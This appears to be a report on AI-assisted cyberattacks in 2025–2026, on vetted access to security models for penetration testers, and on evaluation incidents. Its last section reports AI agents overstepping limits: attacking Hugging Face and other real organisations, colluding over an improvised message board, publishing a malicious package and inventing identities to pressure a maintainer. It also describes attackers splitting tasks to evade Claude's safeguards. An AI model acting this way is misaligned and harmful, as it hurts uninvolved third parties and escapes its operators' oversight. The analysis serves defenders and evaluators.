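SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence", but Anthropic's published account doesn't give its evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic holds the logs and named no victims.

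### Anthropic's cases from 2026

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

One group, GTG-20006, spied on Ukrainian and European governments, armed forces and drone makers. It had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild any that was detected. A person still made each targeting decision. Rebuilding malware this way undermines adversary emulation that replays an attacker's known malware, since the real attacker may have changed it before the test starts.

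Criminals used the models mainly to work faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a separate theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

A lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, most of them connected with European politics. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the WordPress website software. The activist had the staffing of an OC1 or OC2 attacker on RAND's scale, but the number of victims would normally suggest a team.

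The case most relevant to AI developers is GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation. It broke into an AI vendor's evaluation system and stole the keys the vendor used to access several developers' models. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

More autonomy didn't always mean more damage. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that the attacks used familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment.

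These are the company's most notable cases, so they are better evidence of what ambitious attackers can do than of what attackers usually do. Anthropic (2026) also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was making attack tools such as malware, at 67.3% of the accounts. High-risk accounts differed from low-risk ones more in how well people organised the AI's work than in their own technical skill.

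### What Google has seen

Google can see more of what attackers do than a developer that sees only its own model, because its subsidiary Mandiant also investigates break-ins for clients. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. By May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers.

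The May research included the first attacker Google had found with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that Google may have prevented this by finding it first. The company describes the exploit as "developed with AI", while Larsen (2026), a member of the Google team, writes in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that AI assisted its development. Larsen's wording allows for a larger contribution from a skilled person. The attacker was a criminal, whereas RAND associates the search for zero-days with much better-resourced groups.

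### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

From August 2026, attackers increasingly used scaffolds that anyone could download. Government agencies call these agentic offensive frameworks, and many began as tools for authorised testing. The best known is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released in July. The operator types a goal in plain language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands. It has no model of its own, so the operator connects one. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate.

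On 13 November the FBI warned that some attackers using ARTEX had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX installations, with DeepSeek's cheap, open-weight Flash models dominating. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, which a narrowly scoped penetration test is likely to leave out.

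The largest reported case is the October attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which Microsoft attributes to Storm-0940, a group it calls aligned with the Chinese state. Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the FBI notice, says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers, but Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes a later FBI statement that mentions only "attempted authentication". iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) says the security company Huntress found at least 162 customers compromised, about 7% of the attempts.

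Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. iAfrica, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), also citing CrowdStrike, reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because press reports on the ConnectWise case had already described attempted attacks as successful.

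Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a near-autonomous attack in July, in which agents mapped 21 connected government systems and compromised 85 accounts in about four days. This earlier attack may not have involved ARTEX.

The main cases compare as follows:

| Attacker | Share of work done by AI | Model | Way in | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
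| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of tactical work | Claude | Flaws in exposed services, then stolen passwords | Chinese state group; Anthropic, high confidence |
| GTG-20006 | Most routine work, with a person choosing targets | Claude | Phishing and stolen passwords | Russian state; Anthropic calls its finding consistent with public reports |
| GTG-50014 | Nearly all in one theft | Claude, partly on stolen keys | Stolen or leaked credentials | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |
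| GTG-50020 | Much of the testing ran unsupervised | Claude and possibly others, partly on stolen keys | An AI vendor's evaluation system | Russian-speaking criminal |
| GTG-50029 | No figure | Claude and others, on stolen keys | Website flaws and exposed services | One French-speaking activist |
| Storm-0940 | No figure | Unknown, through ARTEX | Compromised application logins | Microsoft: aligned with the Chinese state |
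| Attacker of three South Korean banks | No figure | Claude Code agents, plus ARTEX with an unknown model | Not reported | Chinese-speaking, otherwise unidentified |
| South Korean gang | Mostly used ARTEX | Unknown | Not reported | Police arrested seven suspects |
| Vapor Panda | No figure | Unknown, through ARTEX | Not reported | CrowdStrike: Chinese espionage group |

According to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, some of which knocked out services or breached systems. It said none of the exploited flaws was new. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to numerous incidents but gave no count. In CISA's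 view, the frameworks let attackers move faster and hit more targets but don't change their techniques.

On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help companies and local governments prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026) lists "defend at machine speed" first among the campaign's six themes. The frameworks are noisy, but defenders may not act on the alerts in time. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that deciding to take a live system offline can still take an hour. A red team exercise could measure that delay.

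### How far to trust the evidence

AI developers see misuse only on their own services. Suppose 100 criminal groups use AI, 60 of them with open-weight models on their own machines and 40 through one commercial developer. If the developer catches half of the 40 and publishes those 20 cases, all of them will involve its own model, and a reader could wrongly conclude that criminals depend on commercial AI. Researchers who examine exposed ARTEX installations have a different bias, because they see only one framework and mostly its careless users. Anthropic's and the FBI's accounts could therefore both be accurate, even though Anthropic's cases all involve Claude and the FBI's mostly involve Chinese models.

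IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that an unknown number of the 1,600 ARTEX consoles found online by early November are in criminal hands. Amazon captured records from ARTEX agents on decoy systems, but could not verify what the agents reported doing elsewhere. Claude invented results in the GTG-1002 campaign, so an attacker's own logs may overstate the attacker's success.

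Attacks with self-hosted models leave no record at any AI company. That leaves investigators with the victim's logs, where a burst of fast, methodical activity could also come from conventional scripts. Better evidence comes from the attacker's side, when police seize computers or an operator leaves a console open. Like the exposed logs that Talos studied, this evidence misses the most careful attackers, and this gap matters most for state services.

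Many who report attacks have something to gain from blaming AI. A company that left a default password in place may prefer to say that an unusually advanced attacker got in, and security companies sell protection against such attackers. Anthropic also benefits, because publishing a case shows that it watches for misuse, and finding no hacking on its strongest models supports its argument for their safeguards.

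Governments also have policy interests that may shape their claims about attackers' use of AI. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that Iran used a Chinese AI model in cyberattacks that stopped refrigeration at French supermarkets. He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim. UA.News' *FBI launches Countershift campaign against cyberattacks* links the campaign's launch to attacks on a Texas port and a US Air Force cloud platform, but gives no evidence that the attackers used AI.

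A rise in total attacks is also weak evidence of AI use. El Balad's *FBI يطلق برنامجاً لمواجهة الهجمات السيبرانية المدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) cites a Reuters survey of 16 companies, several of which saw intrusions rise by 30–100% in October. The timing fits the spread of ARTEX, but the survey can't show how many of the extra intrusions involved it.

AI has also made it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Investigators used to treat the scale and sophistication of an operation as a sign of a state or a large criminal group, but Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable signal. Language, choice of targets and links to earlier operations are still useful clues, though a careful attacker can fake some of them.

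### What attackers probably have in late 2026

Based on observed cases, a company planning a test can assume that a capable criminal group has a public attack scaffold and a cheap open-weight model to run in it, and makes some use of generally available commercial models. The NCSC says attackers also buy model access from illegal resellers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, and Anthropic's cases show others using stolen keys. These tools have let small groups scout many organisations at once and, where defences were weak, gain privileged access within hours.

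The claim that most criminal groups work this way is an inference, but the low cost makes it reasonable to plan for. There is no public case of criminals using a restricted model, or using AI to break through defences like those of Zero Energy. The models identified in the observed attacks are weaker than the two that solved that range, and Google's case is weak evidence that criminals can routinely find zero-days with AI. A red team standing in for an OC3 criminal group should therefore have at least an agent and scaffold of the observed kind, since a chatbot alone is not enough.

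Red teams can assume that state services have everything the criminals have, because Anthropic and Microsoft attribute attacks with the same tools to Chinese and Russian groups. State services also build their own scaffolds, as in GTG-1002. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open-source models for intelligence work.

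There is some evidence that attackers use AI to search continuously for new flaws. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, whose AI agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Anthropic doesn't name a state agency behind the group, and two of the operators were undergraduates. If students can run such a programme, a well-funded state agency very probably can too, though this is an inference.

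A state service can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody outside would see it, so the absence of reported cases is weak evidence that it isn't happening. It is unknown whether any state has a private model better than the public ones or a stolen copy of a restricted one. An AI developer that wants protection against OC5 attackers has to allow for both, since RAND defines that tier as years ahead of public knowledge. For less capable tiers, it is reasonable to assume that attackers have at least the best current open-weight model. Since such models trail the leaders by months, that assumption needs updating at least as often as the test does.

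## Which AI models testers may use, compared with attackers

A criminal group can now combine a public attack scaffold with a cheap open-weight model, and a tester can download the same tools. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest closed models to the public with safeguards that block much of a penetration tester's work, and testers need the developer's approval to use versions with fewer safeguards. The access gap, the difference between the AI a tester may use and the AI an attacker can use, therefore depends largely on which of these vetted-access programmes have admitted the tester.

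### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

The public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code and writes fixes but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Testers write these working demonstrations to show clients that a flaw is real and can be exploited. Such blocks can also stop purely defensive work. In an example OpenAI published, the default version of GPT-5.5 blocked a request for a proof of concept to check whether a fix for a publicly known flaw had worked.

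Daybreak removes some of these blocks for approved users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's general-purpose models without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and offers models with extra training in security work, such as finding zero-days and developing exploits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*.

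In August, Red's model was GPT-5.6-Cyber. On 5 November, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber became available to all Red customers that day and that OpenAI planned to give them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. Two firms advertising Red access could therefore have been using different models in November.

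Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since September, individual accounts have also needed hardware security keys. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

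OpenAI also advises Daybreak users to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. Testers working on a live network can't fully follow that advice, so they have to rely more on narrow permissions and human review.

Many clients will encounter these models through a large security firm. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names nine service companies and seven technology companies in its partner programme. The service companies include Accenture, KPMG, NCC Group and SpecterOps. Partners can use Blue or Red in customers' penetration tests and red team exercises. Safeguards can include defined scopes, logging and human oversight, but Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* notes that no fixed set applies to every engagement. Clients have to settle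 the details in the contract, so they should ask which tier and model their testers will use.

### Anthropic's three tiers and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group, which included companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, under a scheme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The members were mostly defending their own software, so the scheme gave little help to an ordinary company's outside testers.

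In October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to a wider group by expanding its *Cyber Verification Program*, a vetting scheme it already ran for its less capable models. The program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response | Identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations |
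| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced flaw research, exploit development, penetration tests, red teaming | As for Blue, plus separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Identity checks, multifactor login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration tests, red teaming, adversary emulation, exploit development | Proof of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices, at most 75 users |
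| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only | Tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Joint review with the US government, at most 25 users |

Anthropic keeps programme members' data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. In every tier it forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and extortion. These bans have little effect on testers, because most rules of engagement would exclude the same things. Approval reduces refusals, but Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

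International Business Times lists Google as a competitor for the same security customers but doesn't describe its access terms.

### Who is left out, and what the client gets

Anthropic lets freelance penetration testers apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration tests for clients. They would have to form a firm to get Red Team Access. Firms without an industry accreditation or similar credential must meet more requirements: a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two or more testers with offensive security certificates, and evidence of recent work. A new firm without such a credential would therefore have to wait a year, even if its founders were two excellent testers.

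Established specialists can join the programme without being widely known. BreachLock (2026), a penetration testing company, announced in July that it had joined the programme, which then had only one level of access.

A firm needs Anthropic's approval to work on its customers' systems, in addition to approval for its tier. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks and client services applications in about one, though high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. A tester who applies after signing a contract may have to start without the model.

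An organisation's location and customers can also affect its access to models. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The terms treat these as factors to weigh and don't name countries. Chinese firms are barred from Project Glasswing, according to a post on X reproduced by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

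Testers can also lose access to a model suddenly. Anthropic refers to a US export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a tester has already downloaded, so the tester can rerun the same test with it a year later.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an outside tester's clients access to its model. OpenAI's partners don't share their access. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, the testing firm's staff operate the model, and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also lets companies build Mythos into security products, where users see a suggested patch or an alert but can't direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company limits direct access because malicious users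 can steer a model most easily when they have it.

Restricting access to a model makes it harder for a company to keep a test up to date, because the company has to hire the testers again or get approval for its own red team to rerun the model on a copy of its network.

### Willingness and skill

OpenAI's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate measures how often a model responds to, rather than refuses, requests on topics such as bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges and combining several exploits. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. In the Red tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

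Blue access removes OpenAI's external filters but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The half-point difference between Blue and the standard model suggests that nearly all refusals of these requests come from the training. Blue access therefore helps testers very little with advanced attack work, although it may help a lot with the everyday defensive work that the filters interrupt.

Refusals matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent has to make five such requests in a row, and the model's answers are independent of one another, GPT-5.6-Cyber would complete all five about 77% of the time, GPT-5.5-Cyber about 6%, and the standard model almost never. A person can rephrase a refused request, as many of RAND's participants did, but an agent working unattended might stop at the first refusal.

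These figures measure how often a model attempts a task, not how often it succeeds. International Business Times reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, despite its 95% completion rate, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%.

The most willing model is not always the most skilled. In August GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's shorter reports. On ExploitBench, a harder exploit test, Sol with Blue access did best within the standard limit of 300 steps, though it had refused 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests. Whether it refuses probably depends on how the task is presented, since a sealed benchmark looks different from a request to break into a company.

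OpenAI wrote the requests, ran the test and sells access to the models, and it doesn't say how many requests it used. It chose difficult ones, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that the standard model refuses nearly everything a tester might ask. The scaffold can also affect whether a model refuses. In the Stanford trial, ARTEMIS met no refusals, while Claude Code refused to take part.

The operators of the GTG-1002 campaign disguised their attack by splitting it into small tasks for Claude. A tester who did the same would be evading the developer's safeguards and could lose their account.

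### What attackers can run

Attackers who can't get a restricted model can still download an open-weight one. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI matched each open-weight model with an older closed model that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. It estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

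The lower figure comes from short, narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. On ranges, which simulate longer attacks, GLM-5.2 reached only the level of Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, but the ranges are closer to what an intruder does.

Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. However, V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a cheaper Claude model from seven months earlier.

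Mythos Preview was announced in April. If the lag held, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection because its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

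A comparison from November suggests that the gap is smaller on some attacks than on others. Vals, which evaluates AI models, built two simulated corporate environments. In one, the model had to enter a company's network through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that an OpenAI model available only through Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's open-weight model 73%.

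In the harder scenario, an attack that crossed from one company to another, the restricted OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek met 21 (68%). If the overall figures are simple averages of the two scenarios, the OpenAI model met about 75% of the objectives in the easier one and DeepSeek about 78%, which fits Mediafax's statement that DeepSeek was level or slightly ahead on some tests. The OpenAI model's overall advantage would then have come entirely from the harder scenario, which is relevant to a thief trying to reach an AI developer through a supplier.

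An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2–3, compared with $17–46 for the restricted OpenAI model. For the price of one attempt with the OpenAI model, an attacker could make between 5 and 23 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help most if spread across many targets, since repeated failures on one network may alert its defenders.

Two simulated networks are a small sample. Mediafax also calls the restricted model GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, so Vals apparently didn't test GPT-6 Cyber. The gap between attackers and the best-equipped testers may therefore be wider than 81% to 73%.

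In other autumn tests, open-weight models matched or outperformed closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security had seven models look for flaws in web applications built with 14 planted flaws each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, a difference of one flaw in 14. Each confirmed finding cost $0.81 with DeepSeek and $31.85 with GPT-5.6 Sol, though these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan.

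Tsarimi (2026), of the security company Enclave, reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* that the model broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in the company's benchmark for a total of $4.65. Five of the 11 break-ins used routes that Enclave had not planned.

Both companies tested targets they had built themselves, and Booz Allen's trial showed that models that do equally well on planted flaws can perform very differently on real ones. Attackers using open-weight models are probably almost as good as those using the leading models at finding ordinary mistakes in web applications, but further behind at finding new flaws in well-tested products.

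### Which testers are ahead

Firms with access to GPT-6 Cyber, or to Mythos models through Anthropic's Red Team or Specialized tiers, have better models than the criminal groups that investigators have described. None of those groups is known to have used a restricted model. The firms' advantage should be largest on long attacks and hard targets. Whether they also have better models than state services is unknown.

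Testers with only Blue or Defense Access have strong models for reading code and judging whether a flaw is real, but those models may refuse to help with an attack. They can use an open-weight model for the refused steps, which brings them roughly level with a well-equipped criminal group.

Freelancers, new firms and testers in excluded countries can also use open-weight models. Testers shut out of every programme lack the best models, but if their clients accept open-weight ones, they are no worse off than criminals who also rely on them. Some clients may object to Chinese models, which have led the recent open-weight tests, although no outside provider sees the client's data if testers run the model on their own machines.

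Only testers who use no AI agent, or just a chatbot, are clearly behind. Most of the firms in CREST's survey fit that description. The survey doesn't show how many wanted an agent and were refused one, but refusals can't explain every case, because open-weight models were available to them all. For most clients, testers' habits are probably a bigger reason for weak tools than developers' restrictions.

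### Does restriction buy time?

Developers argue that attackers will get these capabilities anyway, and that restricted access lets defenders find and fix flaws first. Anthropic calls this head start a window of time, and AISI makes a similar point about how long open-weight models take to catch up.

There is some evidence that defenders use the window. Anthropic said in June that Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a paper summarised in the X post that Mediafax reproduced, compares 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese technology firms. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per company each month. The gain was about 40% compared with 26 large companies outside China, which are a closer match. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been improving faster already, and the count covers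 only disclosed flaws. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

Critics say the restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models have often refused many defenders' requests. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Vals tests, says access limits may work less well than developers hoped.

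O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that vetting gives large vendors a useful head start. He worries about independent open-source maintainers, who can't afford such contracts but have to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to reduce this problem. Anthropic lets maintainers apply for Defense Access and has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI says it is using computing power to repair open-source code for free.

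Restricting access to AI models can delay criminals and help the makers of widely used software, but it can also weaken the tests that smaller firms sell. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many capable testers the access programmes turn away, a number that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes in its programme terms. The case for restriction also weakens as the gap between restricted and open-weight models narrows, because restriction inconveniences testers for as long as it lasts but holds attackers back only until a comparable open model appears.

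The lag also affects how long a test result stays useful. If the lag remains at 4 to 7 months, attackers could have an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. A company whose testers used GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 has learned something about those attacks and can make repairs before they become cheap to carry out. If its testers had used the best open-weight model instead, it would have learned only about attacks that criminals could already carry out.

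## AI agents that left the agreed scope, and rules of engagement

A vetted tester's model refuses less, which makes it a better stand-in for an attacker but also a bigger hazard if it strays onto systems the client doesn't own. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in their cyber evaluations had targeted real organisations or people who had never agreed to take part. All three had reduced the models' safeguards on purpose, to measure their full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* describe different kinds of failure:

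| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | May to July 2026 | One incident in January 2026, the others from April | 25–28 July 2026 |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents communicating, about 700 attacking Hugging Face | 7 runs in 4 incidents | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Setting that failed | Isolated agents could reach an internal software server that was itself online | Irregular's test environments had internet access by mistake | AISI allowed internet access and set no limits on its use |
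| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, when it reviewed old records | AISI's security team |
| Main changes | Stricter isolation, less internet access, more monitoring of the models' reasoning | Monitors that end a run, and new rules for outside testers | Finer network controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, the benchmark for writing exploits, inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the internal server. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold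 the solutions. Many kept attacking for days after they had an answer because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring also checked how they had found it.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating. METR also found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. OpenAI (2026) adds that the models used four accounts on four other services.

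OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the server. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board, so they rebuilt the server and restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

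In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model attempting a capture-the-flag challenge had broken into a real organisation. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real and continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

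In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, as the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when it saw hints that the attack was unauthorised. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most replays. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

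Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions at AISI, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A faulty prompt led some agents to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope, but others went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible causes, including that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

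### What carries over to a client's test

These tests all measured what models could do, with no client and no agreed target on the internet, so their rates are a poor guide to client tests. Anthropic's first review found about one bad run in 23,500 and AISI found one in 12. The rates differ so much mostly because of the set-ups. After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, though they do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. AISI published its own report the following week.

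A client test has the advantage of involving far fewer runs, and the testers can truthfully tell the agent that every system is real. That removes the excuse Mythos 5 gave, but it does not prevent Opus 4.7's mistake of assuming that a real company was a permitted target because it was reachable.

The most worrying similarity is how agents behave when a task has no solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) requires outside evaluators to confirm in advance that each challenge is solvable, because agents that can't finish tend to search more widely. A client can't confirm this, since the test is meant to find out whether a route exists. If the company's defences are good, the agent is in much the same position as those stuck on the 198 unsolved tasks, and is on a real network. The agent therefore needs permission to finish by reporting that it found nothing.

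Newer models may not solve the problem. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The published example closest to a client test is the Stanford-led trial on a university network. No agent left the agreed scope in that trial, but it used weaker models than those in the summer's incidents. Clients and testing firms usually keep their results confidential, so a lack of publicised cases would be weak evidence that agents behave better in paid work.

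### Rewriting the rules for an agent

NIST's 2008 testing guide includes a template for rules of engagement. It covers the purpose of the test, the people involved, the schedule, the testers' location and equipment, the target systems, the permitted and excluded techniques, how to handle data and incidents, and the signatures of those who authorise the work. The template relies on professionals to interpret it sensibly. Happe and colleagues point out that testers can list everything a conventional testing tool might do, but an agent's actions are hard to predict or to explain afterwards. Several clauses therefore have to become technical limits that the agent can't override.

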